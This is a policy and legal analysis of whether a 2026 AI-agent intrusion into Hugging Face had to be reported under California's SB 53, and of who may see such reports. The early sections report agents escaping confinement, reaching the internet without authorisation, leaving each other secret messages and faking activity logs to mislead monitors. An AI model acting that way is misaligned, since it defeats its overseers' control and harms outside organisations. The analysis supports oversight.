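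Arnold and Llerena likewise conclude that the second condition is at least arguably met, because as far as they know nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI's description of the models' actions as unintended supports this conclusion. The exclusion more plausibly applies to an earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was designed to elicit an escape. KQED reports that a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. But the model went further than the researcher had asked and found a way to the wider internet, and the exclusion might not cover that part.

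OpenAI could reply that a company which turns off a model's safeguards and tells it to hack has invited it to attack whatever confines it. This argument is reasonable, but it would exempt much dangerous behaviour during the tests most likely to reveal it. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include telling the authorities promptly about emerging risks. And the exclusion would not cover everything that happened. In May, agents in training runs, not evaluations, began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and by 26 May agents had used that service to reach the internet.

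The case that the agents used deception is stronger now than it was in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, which found, according to Mission Local, that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents faked the logs to mislead the people monitoring them, that would be a very clear example of a deceptive technique against a developer.

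The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents had cooperated in an unauthorised attack on a company unconnected to the test. SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase. The case for a material increase is fairly strong if the comparison is with what OpenAI believed about its models before July, but weak if the incident must bring a disaster on the statutory scale noticeably closer.

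So the evaluation exclusion probably does not settle the question, and a company could defend either answer in good faith. This reporting system is awkward because, as Arnold and Llerena argue, officials often need the facts in a report to tell whether deception occurred or risk increased, yet the company must answer those questions before it has any duty to file.

### When the deadline would have fallen

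If the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to report it if discovery came on 19 July, or until 4 August if discovery came when the company made the connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, before either deadline, but publication alone would not have satisfied the duty to file with Cal OES.

The dates change if the reportable event was the models' subversion of OpenAI's controls, which began before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that it need not stop. On 5 July another alert led them to a compromised internal service, which they took offline. Counting from these alerts gives deadlines of 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, and 20 July.

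OpenAI can answer that it had not yet discovered the incident because, according to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. But if discovery requires senior staff to understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

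### Cal OES's testimony and the reaction

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state privacy and consumer protection hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about the faked logs. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

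That is a fair description of the law. AI companies suffer cyberattacks like any other business, and the state would gain little from a report on each stolen password. But OpenAI's own models carried out this attack, and one might expect a law on frontier AI to cover that kind of event. Reporting it would also have taken OpenAI very little effort, since a report can be so short.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

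Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thinks SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such losses of control. He also asks what OpenAI knew before July and why it carried on as usual. The independent investigation could not resolve these questions because OpenAI limited it to 26 June through 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A report to Cal OES would not have resolved them either, since none of the four required items concerns earlier warnings.

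Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. The investigation does not have to depend on whether OpenAI should have filed a report, because OpenAI must also follow its published framework. That framework has to cover how OpenAI responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The public learned of Anthropic's and Meta's incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

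### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, would not have settled the matter, because they define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York allows only 72 hours for a report, as CSIS notes, but that shorter deadline applies only to events that a company has to report.

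### Proposals to widen the definition

OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack. Newsom's office, answering criticism of his veto of SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolved. But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES change that definition by regulation, so the Legislature would have to amend it.

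On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting Cal OES and national experts. One subject was whether to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The order did not itself change what companies must report.

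The state published the recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would expand incident reporting, require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Cal OES lacks that power under SB 53.

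Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. Companies would report stolen weights and losses of control even if nobody was hurt, along with unexpected abilities in biology or hacking and serious security failures. To keep the burden manageable, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. Regulators could drop a type of event from the list once they understood it well. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been reportable under this approach without anyone having to decide whether the models were deceptive. But deciding what is "unexpected" also takes judgement, so companies would still need rules with clear examples.

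The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, published eight days before the state's recommendations, also concluded that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort incoming reports as a separate design question. A wider definition would make sorting more pressing for Cal OES, which would have to pick out the urgent reports from a larger number. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES.

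None of the November proposals is law as of early December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. Until the Legislature acts, a company whose models repeat the Hugging Face intrusion can argue that it is not required to report the incident.

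## Who may see the reports

If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to Cal OES, the public would have had no right to read the report. Under SB 53, the Public Records Act does not apply to reports from companies or covered employees. A few officials may read the original reports and pass some of them on. From 2027, the Governor and Legislature get anonymised totals.

### What the Public Records Act normally allows

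Anyone may ask a state or local agency in California for its records. A public record is any writing about the public's business that an agency has prepared, owned, used or kept, so a document that a company files with an agency usually counts. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must redact that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate from it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1608* (2026), an analysis of a bill on oversight of the state's high-speed railway, describes two kinds of exemption from disclosure. An agency must withhold some records, but it may choose to release others if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in withholding them.

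Voters added the right of access to the California Constitution in 2004. Courts must narrowly interpret any law that limits the right, and the Legislature must state what interest the limit protects and why it needs protecting.

### The exemption and the reason for it

Section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code exempts three kinds of document:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES;
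- large frontier developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models;
- covered employees' reports under SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

The California Legislature's only stated reason for keeping all three kinds of report confidential is that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Trade secrets are not part of this finding, although other clauses of SB 53 protect them.

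The exemption applies to whole documents, so a person who requests an incident report is not entitled even to the date of the incident. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES to publish a report, but the public is not on the act's list of who may receive one, so it is unclear whether the agency could. The exemption covers only the reports themselves, so Cal OES would need some other ground to refuse a request for a log of how many reports it has received.

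The exemption stops outsiders from demanding a report, but it does not limit which officials inside the agency may open it. It also does not make the author anonymous, since the Attorney General's staff may know who wrote the report.

Separate redaction rules cover the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish themselves. A developer may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The business associations that opposed the bill objected to having to justify redactions and wanted no duty to disclose such information at all. SB 53 has no clause letting the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies, though SB 1047 would have allowed this, according to the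 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 also does not give companies a right to redact parts of what they send to Cal OES. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports may reach the Legislature and Governor without information that companies call trade secrets. That could happen, but officials would decide what to remove. Because an incident report has to contain so little, a company that wants to keep something from officials can more easily leave it out of the report.

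### Where each document can go

| | Incident report | Internal-use risk summary | Covered employee's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State office that receives it | Cal OES | Cal OES | Attorney General |
| Need-to-know limit on staff access | Only if it relates to internal use | Yes | None in SB 53 |
| Express power to send it to other bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counted in an annual report | Yes | No | Yes |

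The need-to-know rule applies to reports related to internal use. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need for the information and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. The rule's wording is broad enough to include an incident report about a model that a company was using internally. SB 53 sets no such limit for other incident reports, but Cal OES tells companies and members of the public that they can submit both incident reports and risk summaries "confidentially" through its portal.

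The Attorney General and Cal OES may, but need not, send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The employee's confidentiality is not among the things they must consider. They can send the report despite the risks, and SB 53 does not require them to notify the company or the employee.

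The transfer power does not cover internal-use summaries, so a legislator who wants to know what companies have told the state about their unreleased models has no clear way to find out. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but the Legislature, which makes that policy, may never see this part of the evidence.

### The annual reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must also protect the confidentiality of covered employees.

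The Assembly committee's analysis called these "public summaries", but SB 53 requires the two offices only to send them to the Legislature and Governor. Members of the public should still be able to request the summaries, because the public records exemption does not cover them. CalMatters points out that the summaries will not identify the models involved.

Neither office appears to have published such a report as of early December 2026. The act doesn't require them until 1 January 2027 and sets no deadline within that year, so the first reports could appear well into 2027.

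### Whistleblowers who go to the state

LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in the channels to the Attorney General and Cal OES. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, but the state doesn't have to offer them the same option when they report to it. Luskin notes that SB 53 mentions a covered employee's confidentiality only in the rule on the Attorney General's annual report, and argues that people need explicit protection before they will risk their careers.

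The criticism is mostly right, but it overlooks the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires officials to keep what a caller tells them confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and the employer. This requirement ends with the initial review, and it may not cover an employee who writes to the Attorney General instead of calling.

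An employee can report without giving their name, but this makes it harder for investigators to ask further questions. The details in the report may still reveal who wrote it, as they may in a company's own anonymous process.

### An employee who is not covered

SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from public disclosure only if they come from covered employees. If a product engineer with no responsibility for severe incidents writes to the Attorney General that the company has breached its published framework, Section 1102.5 protects the engineer from retaliation. But if someone requests the letter, the Attorney General needs another legal ground to withhold it.

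A California Legislature analysis of an earlier bill lists several general exemptions that might apply, including those for investigative files, files whose release would invade personal privacy, and records that other laws protect, such as the Evidence Code's rules on privilege. An agency can also withhold a record if the public interest in doing so clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. (The analysis uses old section numbers, but California Legislature's *CA AB473*, which reorganised the act in 2021, kept the exemptions of the old section 6254.) The Attorney General could probably keep the engineer's name private on one of these grounds, but might have to release the parts of the letter that don't identify anyone.

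The engineer might do better to use the Cal OES portal if the concern is a critical safety incident, because the exemption covers incident reports no matter who submits them. It may not cover a report of an event that does not meet the definition, which is also a problem for companies. Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was not a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had filed a voluntary report about it, a requester could have argued that the exemption did not apply.

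### A report sent to a federal agency

Cal OES could send an incident report to a federal agency that investigates cyberattacks, and California's exemption would still protect Cal OES's own copy if the federal agency agreed to keep the report confidential. An agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption, but Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505* shows an exception for sharing with a government agency on that condition. Within the receiving agency, only people whom its head has authorised in writing may then obtain the report.

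SB 53 does not require Cal OES to get such an agreement, though it would be careless not to. If someone requested the federal agency's copy, the agency would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, including those for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. California's finding about public safety would not bind that agency. The same would be true of a report that a covered employee made directly to a federal authority.

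### An annual report about very few companies, or none

The reports are hard to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers. LawAI could name only two in January 2026, and even eight would be too few to make anonymity easy. If the 2027 report described one loss of control that injured someone, most readers would identify the company from the news. Cal OES could make the description vague enough to fit any developer, but then legislators would learn very little from it. The Attorney General has a harder problem, because a company that reads about a single employee's warning on biological weapons may be able to work out who gave it.

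A report of zero incidents would be safe to publish but hard to interpret. It might mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had failed to report, or that they had decided an event did not qualify, as Cal OES did about Hugging Face. The act requires a report every year, so Cal OES should still produce one after a year without incidents. It could make the annual report more useful by including how many incident reports it received and how many it judged to fall outside the definition, although nothing requires that.

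### The case for secrecy

One argument for the exemption is that a risk summary might describe what an unreleased model can do, which would interest competitors and criminals. The business associations quoted the governor's working group in support of the exemption, but the passage only partly supports it. The group advised care with specific vulnerabilities, but also said that general details about risks can be public without undermining security. That is a reason to black out sentences, as the Public Records Act already allows, but a weak reason to withhold entire documents. A bare incident report may contain nothing that needs to be blacked out.

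Publishing a report too early can also do harm. Thieves who have stolen a model's weights would learn that the company had noticed, and a description of a software flaw could help other attackers before anyone had fixed it. These are good reasons to delay publication, but they get weaker as the months pass, and SB 53's exemption has no expiry date.

The high-speed rail bill, AB 1608, offered a narrower approach in June 2026. It would let an inspector general withhold a report, or part of one, that posed a "substantial and articulable risk". The inspector general would have to release the rest, announce that material had been withheld and why, and reconsider the decision at least every 120 days. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, hoped the bill could be a model for similar watchdog agencies. The same rules would suit incident reports well. OpenAI and outside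 investigators have already published far more about the Hugging Face intrusion than SB 53 requires companies to tell the state about any incident.

Companies may write more openly if they know that rivals and journalists will not read their reports, and voluntary disclosure has not worked well so far. CalMatters cites a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. But SB 53 makes incident reports compulsory, and a large developer that fails to file one faces a penalty whether or not the public can read it. Confidentiality could still encourage a company to add detail beyond the minimum, but outsiders can't check whether it does. The case for confidentiality is much stronger for employees, since exposure could end a career. However, they most need protection from their employer finding out, and an exemption from public records requests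 provides only some of that.

The last assumption is that officials can act on the reports without publicity. The Attorney General can do so when a company has broken the law. But if a danger breaks no law, neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services has clear power to intervene, and public pressure might be the only way to get the company to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend partly on press reports, and the exemption keeps some of the most useful material from the press.

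### What outsiders can check

SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months by the August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion, yet Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan still found it unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan also called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Neither remark shows that companies were breaking the law, but if the chair of the committee that examined the bill could not tell whether they were complying, ordinary Californians had little chance of knowing.

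Outsiders can at least check the documents that companies must publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", and its published framework requires safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

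OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI may always have intended its reading, but a framework does not much constrain a company that can decide what the wording means when it releases a model.

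The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Enforcement agencies often decline to discuss possible cases, partly to protect evidence and partly to be fair to companies that may have done nothing wrong. The refusal does not come from SB 53's exemption. The office can speak when it chooses, as Bonta did about the Hugging Face hack. Without such an announcement, the public cannot tell whether the state examined and rejected the Midas Project's complaint or never looked at it.

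The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have made companies also publish their assessments of internal-use risk, which watchdogs could have compared with the frameworks. Under the final law, only the few people at Cal OES with a need to know can make that comparison.
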